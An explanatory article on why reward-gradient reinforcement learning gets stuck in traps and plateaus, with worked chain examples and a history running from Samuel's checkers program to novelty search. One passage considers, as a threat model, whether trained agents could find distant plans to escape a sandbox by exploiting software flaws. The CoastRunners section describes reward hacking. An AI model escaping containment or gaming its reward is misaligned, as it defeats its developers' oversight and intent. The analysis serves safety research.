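# Local optima in reinforcement learning, and whether following the reward gradient can find distant plans

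## What it means to follow a reward gradient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns from numerical rewards. The program tries something, receives a number that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself to make higher numbers more likely, without ever being shown the correct action. Researchers have used this approach to train programs to play board games and video games, control robots and, more recently, write software.

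A learning algorithm estimates which small change in behaviour would raise the reward, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. It may stop at a behaviour that no small change can improve, even when a very different behaviour would earn more reward. It may also stall where no small change looks better than any other.

### Agents, policies and returns

The standard description of reinforcement learning separates the agent, which chooses actions, from the environment, which is everything those actions affect. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, presents their interaction as a loop. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a single number.

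The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In a small problem it can be a table of probabilities. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ (theta). A policy normally assigns a probability to each available action, so the same agent may act differently in the same situation. This randomness is the simplest form of exploration, which means trying actions that the current policy does not rank highest to find better ones.

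An episode is one complete run, such as a game or an attempt at a programming task. The return is the total reward collected during the episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards a little. In Murphy's example, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by one percent, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

The aim of training is to find parameters that make the average return as high as possible:

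J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ]

Here τ (tau) is everything that happened in one episode, R(τ) is its return, and E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, weighted by probability.

### The policy gradient

The gradient of J is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the average return changes when that parameter changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Together, the slopes give the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average return fastest, and this direction is called the reward gradient.

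An algorithm can't simply look the gradient up, because that would require knowing the probability and the return of every possible episode. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of algorithms, named REINFORCE, that get around the problem. In its simplest form the formula behind them is:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

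∇ means "gradient of", and π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action aₜ it took in situation sₜ at step t. The sum runs over the steps of the episode. The gradient of the average return is therefore the average, over episodes, of each episode's return multiplied by the direction in parameter space that would make that episode's actions more likely.

A small change in θ affects J only by changing how probable each episode is, so ∇J is the sum, over all possible episodes, of the return times the gradient of the episode's probability. For any probability P, ∇P equals P × ∇ log P. Substituting this turns ∇J into a sum weighted by P, which is an average over episodes that the policy generates, so we can estimate it by running the policy. The logarithm also simplifies the probability of an episode, which is a long product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and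 the environment's responses, by turning it into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient, and the algorithm needs no model of how the environment works.

In practice, the algorithm runs the policy for a batch of episodes and multiplies each episode's return by the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. It then averages the results and moves θ a small step in the direction of the average. Williams proved that these updates follow the true gradient on average.

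The method can therefore reinforce only behaviour that occurred, because every term in the batch average comes from an episode the agent went through. A sequence of actions that is absent from the batch contributes nothing, even if it would have earned a hundred times more. A neural network shares parameters between situations, so reinforcing one action can make similar actions more likely elsewhere. But this effect does not depend on the return of the absent sequence, and is as likely to lead away from that sequence as toward it.

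*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the update as raising the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowering it for actions that lead to low returns. The lowering usually requires subtracting a baseline from each return, typically the average of recent returns. Without a baseline, if all returns are zero or positive, the update pushes up every action it samples, only by different amounts. Williams describes a learner with two possible outputs that both earn a positive reward. It performs a kind of biased random walk and can settle on the worse output. With a baseline, below-average episodes push their own actions down, but this doesn't show which of the untried alternatives is good.

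### A ten-step chain

A task small enough to solve by hand shows how following the reward gradient can go wrong. An agent faces a chain of ten steps. At each step it continues with probability p and otherwise stops. This probability is the same at every step, so p is the policy's only parameter. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing all ten steps, 0.1 for stopping at the first step, and 0 for stopping anywhere in between.

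The agent finishes with probability p¹⁰ and quits at once with probability 1 − p, so the average return is

J = p¹⁰ + 0.1(1 − p)

and its slope in p is 10p⁹ − 0.1.

The policy gradient formula gives the same answer from sampled episodes. In Williams's rule, the gradient of the log-probability of a single yes-or-no choice is 1/p when the agent continues and −1/(1 − p) when it stops. An episode that finishes has ten continuations and a return of 1, so it contributes 10/p. An episode that quits at once has a return of 0.1, so it contributes −0.1/(1 − p). Episodes that stop midway have a return of zero and contribute nothing, however far they got. Finishing has probability p¹⁰ and quitting at once has probability 1 − p, so their expected contributions are 10p⁹ and −0.1.

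The push toward quitting is 0.1 whatever the value of p, while the push toward finishing depends on how often the agent already finishes and is tiny when finishing is rare. They balance where p⁹ = 0.01, at p of about 0.60. Below that point the slope is negative, and following it takes p down to 0, where the agent always quits and earns 0.1. Above it the slope is positive, and following it takes p up to 1, where the agent always finishes and earns 1.

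An untrained agent that treats its two options alike starts at p = 0.5, on the wrong side. Each step of training improves its return, but it ends up with only a tenth of the available reward. Always quitting is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the policy improves it, although a very different policy would earn more. To leave it, the agent would have to accept an average return below 0.1 until p passes 0.77. Murphy accordingly describes the product of gradient training as "a locally optimal policy", and Williams ended the 1992 paper by listing an apparent susceptibility to "false optima" among the approach's main disadvantages.

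### What sampling adds

The calculation so far uses the exact slope. A real learner estimates the slope from a batch of episodes, which makes the problem worse near the dividing line.

At p = 0.62, the true slope is about +0.035, so exact gradient steps would raise p until every episode succeeds. But 0.62¹⁰ is about 0.0084, so only about one episode in 119 finishes, and a batch of 16 episodes contains no success about 87 percent of the time. In such a batch, the only episodes with any return are the ones that quit at once, typically six of them. The estimated slope is then about −0.1, so the update lowers p.

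The estimate is still correct on average, because a success in the batch produces a push of about +0.9, which outweighs many small downward pushes. But the success has to come before p falls below the dividing line. Suppose each update moves p by 0.05 times the estimated slope. Five batches in a row without a success then take p from 0.62 to about 0.595, across the line, and the chance of five such batches in a row is about 56 percent. Below the line, even the exact gradient leads to quitting, and successes become rarer with every step down. Subtracting a baseline changes little here, since it only shrinks the average push in a batch without successes from about −0.10 to about −0.09.

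*Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL*, an online tutorial, notes that the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to the number of episodes averaged, so larger batches help. But even the chain, with one parameter and ten steps, needs nearly 1,800 episodes per update at p = 0.62 before the typical error is as small as the slope itself.

The tutorial also includes a similar experiment. A policy draws a number from a bell curve centred on 0 and earns 1 if the number lands within 0.5 of 5, and 0 otherwise. With the starting settings, roughly one draw in 110 succeeds. For a long time at first, the curve grew wider while its centre barely moved. Once the policy had found the rewarded region, the centre moved there and the curve narrowed. Rare successes were enough for the policy to learn here because there was no smaller reward elsewhere to draw it away.

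### Fifty steps and no consolation prize

If the chain has fifty steps and no reward for quitting, the average return is p⁵⁰ and the slope is 50p⁴⁹, which is positive for every p above zero. The trap is gone, and every small increase in p raises the average return. The table compares the two chains.

| p | Ten steps: one finish in | Ten steps: slope | Fifty steps: one finish in | Fifty steps: slope |
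|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,024 | −0.08 | 1.1 quadrillion | 0.00000000000009 |
| 0.62 | 119 | +0.035 | 24 billion | 0.000000003 |
| 0.70 | 35 | +0.30 | 56 million | 0.000001 |
| 0.80 | 9 | +1.2 | 70,000 | 0.0009 |
| 0.90 | 3 | +3.8 | 194 | 0.29 |

With the same step size as before and an exact gradient, an agent that starts the fifty-step chain at p = 0.90 reaches p = 1 in three updates, while one that starts at p = 0.62 needs about 77 million. The second agent starts on a plateau, a region where the slope is so close to zero that learning barely progresses. The slope is small there because the agent rarely succeeds. Discounting contributes little, since at one percent per step a reward fifty steps away keeps about 60% of its value.

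*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) analyses a chain of H + 2 states in which the agent chooses among four actions and the only reward lies at the far end. It proves that if the policy gives the useful action a probability below one quarter in every state, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3) to the power H/4, so the bound shrinks by a factor of three for every four states added. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature get little help either. The paper also points out the extreme case, in which a policy that never reaches a rewarded state has a gradient of exactly zero, so a learner that checks only whether the gradient has vanished cannot distinguish it from an optimal one.

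The same authors add an important qualification. Their chain is hard for methods that follow the policy gradient, but it is not hard in general. Algorithms that keep track of which states they have visited, and deliberately head for the unfamiliar ones, solve it with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. (Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the gradient does reach the best policy under certain conditions, chiefly that training starts from a wide enough range of states.)

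Whether a task's length makes it hard to learn depends on the task. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common view that the probability of stumbling on a rewarded sequence falls exponentially with the number of steps. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved a model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending up near a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions in which the agent had to be right at once, and with the distance between the agent's initial endpoint and the target. By their formula, starting six target-widths away instead of three makes learning roughly a hundred thousand times slower. Splitting the journey into more time steps made almost no difference, apart from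 a fairly short extra phase in which the agent straightened its path.

The two accounts are compatible. In Vastola and Rajan's model, only the sum of the movements matters, and the starting policy is set up so that extra steps do not make the target harder to hit. In the chain, each extra step is one more thing that has to go right. In both, the difficulty depends on how often the starting policy succeeds. A fifty-step chain at p = 0.909 is no harder to finish than a ten-step chain at p = 0.62. Vastola and Rajan also found that when conditions varied widely from one episode to the next, the variation acted as an implicit curriculum, and learning time grew polynomially instead of exponentially.

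### Trap, plateau and unsampled success

A gradient learner can thus miss a better policy for three reasons. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the learner had the exact gradient at every step.

In a trap, or local optimum, even the exact gradient leads the learner to the inferior policy and keeps it there, as in the ten-step chain below 0.60. More data doesn't help, because it only gives a more accurate estimate of that same gradient.

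On a plateau, the exact gradient points the right way but is so small that progress takes an impractical number of steps. Taking that many steps, or much larger ones, would work in principle. When the gradient is estimated, noise can also easily swamp it. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) therefore models learning under sparse reward (reward that comes only at rare events, such as finishing the whole task) as a random walk over a mostly flat surface.

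The exact gradient may be usable even when the learner never samples a success, but the learner then can't estimate it from its samples, as in the ten-step chain at 0.62. This problem is common in current practice. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) examined training in which the algorithm compares groups of 32 attempts at the same problem. It found that early on, under sparse reward, most groups contained only failures and so provided no signal.

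The three causes often occur together. The fifty-step chain at 0.62 is a plateau, and its successes also go unsampled, since one episode in 24 billion is too rare to appear in any realistic batch. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about their own chain, where estimates from random exploration will be zero. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, running a thousand copies of the agent in parallel helps with unsampled success but not with a trap.

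### Distant plans and closed environments

A distant plan is a sequence of actions that earns reward only when it is complete and that the current policy almost never produces. Finishing the fifty-step chain is a distant plan for an agent at p = 0.62, but not for one at p = 0.95, which finishes one time in 13. Distance depends on both the plan and the policy, so it can shrink while the plan stays the same. It shrinks as coverage increases, where coverage is the probability that the starting policy already gives to successful behaviour.

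Rewarding partial progress also makes a plan less distant. If each completed step of the fifty-step chain earned a reward of just 0.01, the slope at p = 0.62 would rise from about three billionths to about 0.07, and learning would start immediately. Whether a real plan is distant therefore depends partly on whether some of its parts are useful on their own.

These questions matter in AI safety because developers often train and test agents in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. To get out, the agent might have to notice a flaw in the software, work out how to exploit it, and reach some outside system, with no reward until the last step succeeds. But it gets a steady reward for staying inside and doing its assigned task. On this description, escaping resembles reaching the far end of the chain, and the assigned task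 resembles the reward for quitting, so one might expect gradient training never to find a way out.

This description could be wrong in several places. Training may reward the parts of an escape separately, because developers already train agents to find and fix software flaws. The starting policy may already assign some probability to such plans, as language models do after pretraining on large amounts of human text. And an agent may search for a plan while it is acting, with its parameters fixed, so training only has to produce an agent that searches well, not find the plan itself. The question is whether systems trained by following a reward gradient can find distant plans, including ways out of the environments built to contain them, and if so, how much the gradient contributes to finding them.

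## Hill climbing and its known failures, 1959 to 2003

Following the reward gradient is a form of hill climbing, a search method that tries small changes to a solution and keeps the ones that improve it. The name comes from picturing every possible solution as a point on a landscape, with its score as the height. Researchers were building hill climbing into learning programs by the 1950s, and they soon ran into local optima and plateaus.

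### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that learned to play checkers on an IBM 704. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of 16 features, such as mobility and control of the centre, with another 22 in reserve. The program had to learn good weights for these features. Samuel fixed only the weight on piece advantage, because it defined the task; with its sign reversed, the program would have learned to give its pieces away.

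The program learned during each game. After each of its moves, it compared the score it had given the previous position with a new score, calculated by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the earlier score was probably too low, so the features that had raised it deserved more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections and set the weights from that record. A typical game produced about 20 adjustments, whereas the final result would have supplied only one piece of information.

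Samuel had two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, practice against each other. Alpha changed its weights during play, while Beta's stayed fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. Samuel called this change "fairly drastic and arbitrary", but thought it necessary because the landscape had many "secondary maxima", or local optima, where the program could get trapped.

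The program played extremely poorly at first, but after 28 games observers called it "a better-than-average player", though at least 20 different features had held the largest weight at some point. Samuel revised the procedure to make it steadier and ran a second series of games. He reasoned that if Beta was at a local peak, any small change would make Alpha worse, and Alpha would start losing more than half its games. He saw some signs of this, but thought it would take many more games to be sure.

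The program also had trouble with delayed results. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner. An earlier version, which memorised positions and their scores, handled endgames better, and Samuel concluded that memorising helped most when the results of an action were long delayed. Even that version needed what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every move leaves the game winnable, so these moves all scored the same and the program had no basis for choosing one that made progress. Samuel solved this by reducing a score slightly for each move of delay, much as discounting does. His later program, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, replaced the weighted sum with tables and searched deeper. It played much better but still could not outplay masters.

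### Minsky's mesas

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961), an early survey of the field, explained why hill climbing was attractive. The effort of finding the uphill direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, so a method that works on a small problem might also work on a larger one of the same kind.

Minsky then described two ways hill climbing fails. A climber can stop at a false peak, and must then try larger steps. Minsky thought that on really difficult problems the harder part was "finding any significant peak at all", though many people took false peaks to be the main obstacle. On such problems, a small change to a parameter usually has no effect on performance, but occasionally has a very large one. He called this the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills. A climber taking small steps on a mesa wanders without learning anything, and one taking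 steps big enough to reach the edge is no longer hill climbing.

Minsky's example was a program by Friedberg designed to write other programs. It generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer and ran them on tasks such as computing the AND of two bits. When a program worked, each of its instructions became more likely to appear again in the same place. The system solved some very simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than choosing programs at random would have. Its developers partly blamed the mesa phenomenon, since the system changed only one instruction at a time.

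Minsky thought the deeper trouble was credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many decisions deserve credit for a result. An instruction is usually valuable only in combination with others, so rewarding instructions individually reinforces the wrong thing. Friedberg's group later improved the system to slightly worse than chance, but Minsky argued that their changes had merely made the search more random. The group had real success only when they split a problem into parts and solved them in order, a method that used no reinforcement.

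The same difficulty affects any learner whose only feedback is whether it won. If a chess game involves a million decisions, one could give each a millionth of the credit. Minsky accepted that this works when the decisions contribute more or less independently, but he expected "fantastic" running times for decisions arranged in hierarchies. He proposed two ways around the problem. In the first, the machine would learn which situations usually come before a reward and reward itself for reaching them, although he warned that its values might drift. In the second, it would work through a graded series of problems, each solvable with simple combinations of the methods learned on earlier ones. Without such a series, he thought the machine would need either advanced abilities supplied at the start or exploration on the scale of biological evolution.

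Minsky doubted that hill climbing alone could produce a general problem solver. But he suggested that plain hill climbing at one level of a system might sometimes appear, at a lower level, as sudden jumps of "insight". If so, a learner could improve gradually and still produce a system that finds plans in leaps.

### How long a random search takes

Whitehead (1991) worked out how long a Q-learning agent might take to reach a goal for the first time. Q-learning stores an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state (each situation the agent can be in). In his analysis, all the estimates start at zero, and the agent receives a reward only when it reaches a goal.

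Until the agent first reaches the goal, every update combines zeros with zeros. The estimates stay at zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action and moves at random. The first success therefore takes as long as a random walk takes to reach the goal. Whitehead simplified the walk by assuming that, away from the outer edge, every state offers the same mix of actions that lead toward the goal, away from it, or neither. Only the agent's distance from the goal then matters, so the problem becomes a random walk along a line.

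The expected time depends on P₊, the chance that a random action leads away from the goal, counting only actions that change the distance to it. If P₊ is above one half, the expected time grows exponentially with the greatest distance from the goal that the environment allows, and each extra unit of distance multiplies the time by roughly P₊/(1 − P₊). At P₊ = 0.55, the time doubles about every three and a half units. If P₊ is exactly one half, the time grows only linearly.

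The greatest possible distance from the goal matters more than the length of the solution. An agent that starts ten steps from the goal will probably drift toward the states farthest from it. It must then get back, though each random step is more likely to take it farther away than closer. Whitehead expected such odds to be common, since a robot fitting engine parts together at random does far more harm than good. He proved the theorem only for his simplified environments, but expected similar behaviour in any learner that begins with an unbiased search.

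He wrote that "learning is more often a transfer than a discovery", and his remedy was help from others. If a critic comments on some of the agent's actions, the worst-case time grows only linearly with the number of states. If the agent can also undo the moves the critic rejects, the time is proportional to the length of the solution.

*Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) proved that the same kind of problem also becomes tractable without help from others, through a simple change to the task's representation or to the initial estimates. If every action gives a reward of −1, for example, actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it turns to the untried ones. The search had taken exponential time because the agent kept no record of what it had tried. This particular fix does little for a policy gradient learner, though. If all failed episodes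 have the same length, they get the same total reward, and the learner still can't tell them apart.

### What REINFORCE added

Williams published REINFORCE a year after Whitehead's analysis. Because its policies choose actions at random, the average reward changes smoothly with the parameters even when each attempt can only succeed or fail. Averaging thus turns the cliff at the edge of Minsky's mesa into a slope. Williams also showed how to combine the method with backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight in a neural network affects its output, so that it could train networks with many layers.

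But the slope may be too slight to follow, as in the fifty-step chain. REINFORCE also assigns credit crudely, weighting every action in an episode by the same return. Williams's guarantee about the average update held for tasks with immediate rewards and some with delayed ones. It did not cover how many episodes a learner needs, how long training takes or how good the final policy is. Later in the 1990s, theorists proved that one version of the policy gradient method converges, but only to a locally optimal policy.

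### Two examples from 2002

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) asked how good a policy a method finds in a reasonable amount of time, rather than where it eventually ends up. They knew of no analysis that answered this for policy gradients, but two small examples suggested that policy gradients did poorly by this measure.

The first is a chain of 50 states with a goal at the right-hand end. In each state, two actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that chooses at random needs three steps on average to get from the first state to the second. Getting from the second to the third takes nine because the agent often falls back first, and the next two advances take 21 and 45. Each number is twice the one before, plus three. For a chain of n states, the average total is 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps. When n is 50, that is about 3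 quadrillion, compared with 49 for an agent that always moves right.

As in the fifty-step chain, the estimated gradient is zero until the agent first succeeds. Kakade and Langford point out that this estimate is quite accurate in size, since the true gradient is extremely small. But it does not give the direction, which a learner needs. Earlier results on how many samples a gradient estimate requires were therefore less reassuring than they seemed, because they concerned the gradient's size.

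The second example has two states, i and j. In each, the agent can stay or cross to the other. Crossing earns nothing, staying in i earns 1 per step, and staying in j earns more, so the best policy is to go to j and stay there. At first the agent spends about 80% of its time in i, and leaving i earns less than staying because the agent doesn't yet stay in j long enough to collect the larger reward. Following the gradient therefore makes the agent more likely to stay in whichever state it is in. But the gradient weights each state by how often the agent visits it, so learning is faster in i. As the agent stays in i more, it visits j less, and learning in j slows further.

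Kakade and Langford followed this process using the exact gradient and vanishingly small steps, so there was no sampling error. The share of time spent in j fell from 0.2 to as low as one in ten million, while the average reward stayed on an extremely flat plateau at 1. A real learner at that point would need about ten million steps to visit j once. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Kakade stresses that this policy is "not even near to any local optima". The learner was on a plateau, but following the gradient had removed most of its initially reasonable chance of visiting j.

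### Changing where episodes start

Kakade and Langford traced both failures to the quantity that gradient methods maximise. The average return from the usual starting point barely changes when the agent improves its behaviour in states it rarely visits, even if it needs those improvements to do well. They proposed starting episodes from a wider range of states, drawn from a restart distribution μ, and improving the average return from those states. In the 50-state chain, if every state is an equally likely start, one episode in 50 begins next to the goal, so the agent can learn the last step first and work backward.

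Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, repeats three steps:

1. A separate routine looks for a policy π′ that chooses better actions than the current policy π, on average over the states that π visits when it starts from μ.
2. The algorithm estimates the size of this average improvement from samples, and stops if it is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise it mixes a little of the new policy into the old one, so that π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′. The fraction α is small enough to guarantee that the return from μ goes up.

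When no policy offers an average improvement of ε or more, the current policy's shortfall from the best possible return is at most

ε / (1 − γ)² × max over s of d*(s) / μ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, d*(s) is the share of discounted time that the best policy spends in state s, and μ(s) is the probability of starting there. The last factor is large if the best policy spends time in states where training seldom starts. With 50 equally likely starting states, the factor can't exceed 50. If every episode starts at the left-hand end, it is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

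These bounds are loose. With a discount of one percent per step, guaranteeing a return within a tenth of the maximum reward could take about seven quadrillion rounds on the 50-state chain, which is no better than the random walk. But doubling the chain's length at the same discount only quadruples the bound on rounds, while the random walk's expected time rises from about 10¹⁵ steps to about 10³⁰.

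The method also needs a way to put the agent into states it would not reach on its own, which usually means a simulator. An update that improves the return from μ can lower the return from the real starting point, so the learner may have to get worse at its actual task for a while. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ using prior knowledge of the states a good policy tends to visit, so for a distant plan, somebody must already know roughly where the plan leads.

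### The view in 2003

By 2003, specialists expected a gradient method to find a local optimum at best, and knew it might stall long before reaching one. They treated exploration as a separate problem that needed its own algorithms. Kakade's thesis likewise covers gradient methods in its first part, among the existing approaches, and exploration in a separate part. In that part, the agent must learn from a single unbroken run, with no simulator or restarts.

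Exploration algorithms with guarantees already existed, but many needed more experience as the number of states grew. That is manageable for a 50-state chain, but Kakade noted that many realistic problems have far too many states, or infinitely many. Other algorithms used a simulator to avoid any dependence on the number of states, but the experience they needed grew exponentially with how far ahead the agent had to plan. Kakade's own algorithms avoided both kinds of growth, but their guarantees were weaker and again depended on starting the agent in the right places.

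## Deep reinforcement learning on games with rare rewards, 2011 to 2021

In the 2010s, researchers began combining reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, which learn features from raw input such as screen pixels, whereas Samuel had chosen the features for his checkers program by hand. The standard test was a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, with the game's score as the reward. By 2017 one program had passed human level on more than 40 of them. Most methods earned almost nothing on a few of the others, and those games became the usual test of exploration.

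### Montezuma's Revenge

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, combined Q-learning with a neural network that estimated the future reward of each joystick action from the screen. The agent usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally chose one at random. The same design learned many games without special tuning, but it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

In that game the player guides an explorer through chambers, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps. The first reward is for a key in the first room, which takes a long series of climbs and jumps to reach. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions earn a reward only about once every half a million steps. DQN does not follow a policy gradient, but like Whitehead's agent, it has nothing to guide it until it first finds a reward.

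The first cause of failure was therefore that agents didn't come across success while playing, but this is only part of the explanation. At one reward per half million steps, an agent that plays for 50 million steps gets about a hundred rewards by luck. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent escapes the first room of Montezuma's Revenge every few million steps, and that several later methods reliably scored about 2,500 without any special exploration. Those methods then stalled because the game's rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

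The end of the first level adds a trap, because the level has four keys for six doors. Each key can open any one door, and opening a door earns points. The final room is behind two doors, so the agent must save two keys for them and leave two of the easier doors shut. An agent that leaves an easy door shut gives up points immediately, and gains nothing in return unless it carries the saved key to the end. The points for the easy doors act like the reward for quitting in the ten-step chain.

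### The CoastRunners boat

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress toward the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

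This case was an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Circling earned more than finishing the course normally could, so even a learner with the exact gradient and unlimited data would have had no reason to finish the race. The case is often listed with the others, but the fault was in the reward, and there was no trap, plateau or unsampled success. Circling also wasn't a distant plan, because each target gave reward immediately and the agent could improve its lap a little at a time.

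OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or training on many similar games so that the agent could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. A simpler fix would be to reward only a fast finish. Circling would then earn nothing, but the reward would be sparse, and the agent might never reach the finish line.

### Runners on their backs

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, reviewed the field's failures from a practitioner's point of view. One of his examples is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forward or backward and earns reward for its speed. In one of his runs, it ended up moving on its back.

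Irpan guesses at how this happened. Early on, the robot moved randomly and earned more by falling forward than by standing still, so the policy learned to fall. It then learned to do a backflip with one hard push, which earned slightly more. Once the robot was reliably landing on its back, wriggling forward from there was easier to learn than getting up and running. Each change raised the reward, but together they led to a policy far worse than running. If Irpan is right, the robot was trapped, because it would have to stop wriggling and practise standing up, and it would earn less until it could run.

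Irpan also retells a colleague's story that closely matches the ten-step chain. An agent was learning to cross a room where penalties were common and rewards were hard to reach. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned to leave immediately, for a total reward of zero.

Another failure looks more like bad luck in sampling. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a pendulum, a small problem in which the reward rises smoothly as the pendulum nears the vertical. The runs differed only in their random numbers, but three failed. He suspects that a learner that doesn't come across good examples early enough predicts more and more strongly that nothing else will work. An unlucky run of batches pushes the ten-step learner across its dividing line in much the same way.

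He concludes that "reward hacking is the exception" and that poor local optima are much more common. This is one practitioner's judgement, not a count of cases. But it fits his list of successes, which mostly had frequent rewards, nearly unlimited practice, or an opponent that improved along with the agent.

### Ray interference

A learner can also stall on one part of a task because it is doing well at another. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in tasks whose parts share one neural network.

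In their smallest example, an agent faces two situations and has two actions. The first action earns 1 in the first situation, the second action earns 1 in the second, and mistakes earn nothing. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly in each. The policy has a separate parameter for each situation and one shared parameter that favours the same action in both, so raising it helps in one situation and hurts in the other. If the learner follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, J₁ changes at the rate

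2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) × J₂(1 − J₂)

The rate for J₂ has the same form with the subscripts swapped. The first term is what the agent learns from the situation itself, and the second is the interference from the other situation.

Suppose J₁ is 0.3 and J₂ is 0.1. J₁ then rises at a rate of 0.069 and J₂ falls at a rate of 0.003, so the agent gets worse in the second situation because it is improving in the first. When J₁ is close to 1, the interference disappears and J₂ can recover, but only at the rate 2[J₂(1 − J₂)]². That rate is 0.016 if J₂ is still 0.1, and 0.0002 if it has dropped to 0.01. The result is a plateau, which is not caused by sampling error because this calculation uses the exact gradient.

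The quantity J(1 − J) explains the slow recovery. The factor 1 − J shrinks as the agent has less left to learn. The factor J arises because the agent learns only from the correct actions it takes, so the worse it is at something, the less useful data it collects. When Schaul and colleagues instead showed the learner the right answers, the factor J and the plateaus disappeared, although the interference was as strong as before.

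In simulations that began with low performance, 20 percent of runs crossed a plateau where the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. With eight situations, most learning curves rose in steps, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The effect could be stronger in a full game, because an agent also tends to spend its time where it already earns reward. Kakade and Langford had shown the same thing in an example with two states. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge may compete in this way, though they did not test it.

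Each of the two ingredients suggests a remedy. Training a separate network for each part of the task removes the interference. Learning partly from behaviour that the current policy didn't generate weakens the link between the agent's skill and the data it learns from. In the small problem, taking random actions even ten percent of the time guarantees some correct examples of every part. One caveat in the paper is that many complex tasks show no visible plateaus, perhaps because common engineering tricks already prevent them.

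### Novelty search

Before any of these failures, Lehman and Stanley (2011) had proposed a remedy. In *Abandoning Objectives*, they suggested ignoring the goal and rewarding any behaviour that differed from earlier behaviour. They argued that on a hard problem, measuring progress toward the goal may itself keep a search from reaching it. They compared such a problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backward.

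They tested this on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had a small neural network that turned sensor readings into movement. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of these networks, made altered copies of the ones that scored best, and gradually added connections. It never calculated a gradient, but repeatedly making small changes to the best performers is still hill climbing. The standard version scored each robot by how close it was to the goal when time ran out, so the maze's dead ends near the goal were local optima.

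Novelty search changed only the score:

1. Record where the robot finished.
2. Compare this position with the finishing positions of the current population and of an archive of past robots.
3. Score the robot by its average distance to the nearest of these positions.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the position to the archive.

A robot that stops in a dead end the search has already found therefore scores badly, however close it is to the goal. The archive also keeps the search from returning to what it has already explored, as a random walk would.

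On the harder of two mazes, the standard version, which selected robots by their progress toward the goal, succeeded in 3 runs out of 40. This was no better than selecting robots at random, which succeeded in 4. Novelty search succeeded in 39. On the easier maze, both novelty search and the standard version always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the standard version. Lehman and Stanley also used novelty search to teach a simulated two-legged robot to walk, and it walked significantly farther than one evolved for distance.

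The method depends on a good description of behaviour. In a maze, the robot's finishing position works well, and the method still worked when the description included 200 positions along the route. It also worked, but about three times more slowly, when the description recorded only which of 16 squares the robot ended in. When the description was the robot's distance from the goal, however, the method succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, all positions at the same distance are identical, so the method can overlook a useful position on the other side of the maze if it is as far from the goal as a dead end.

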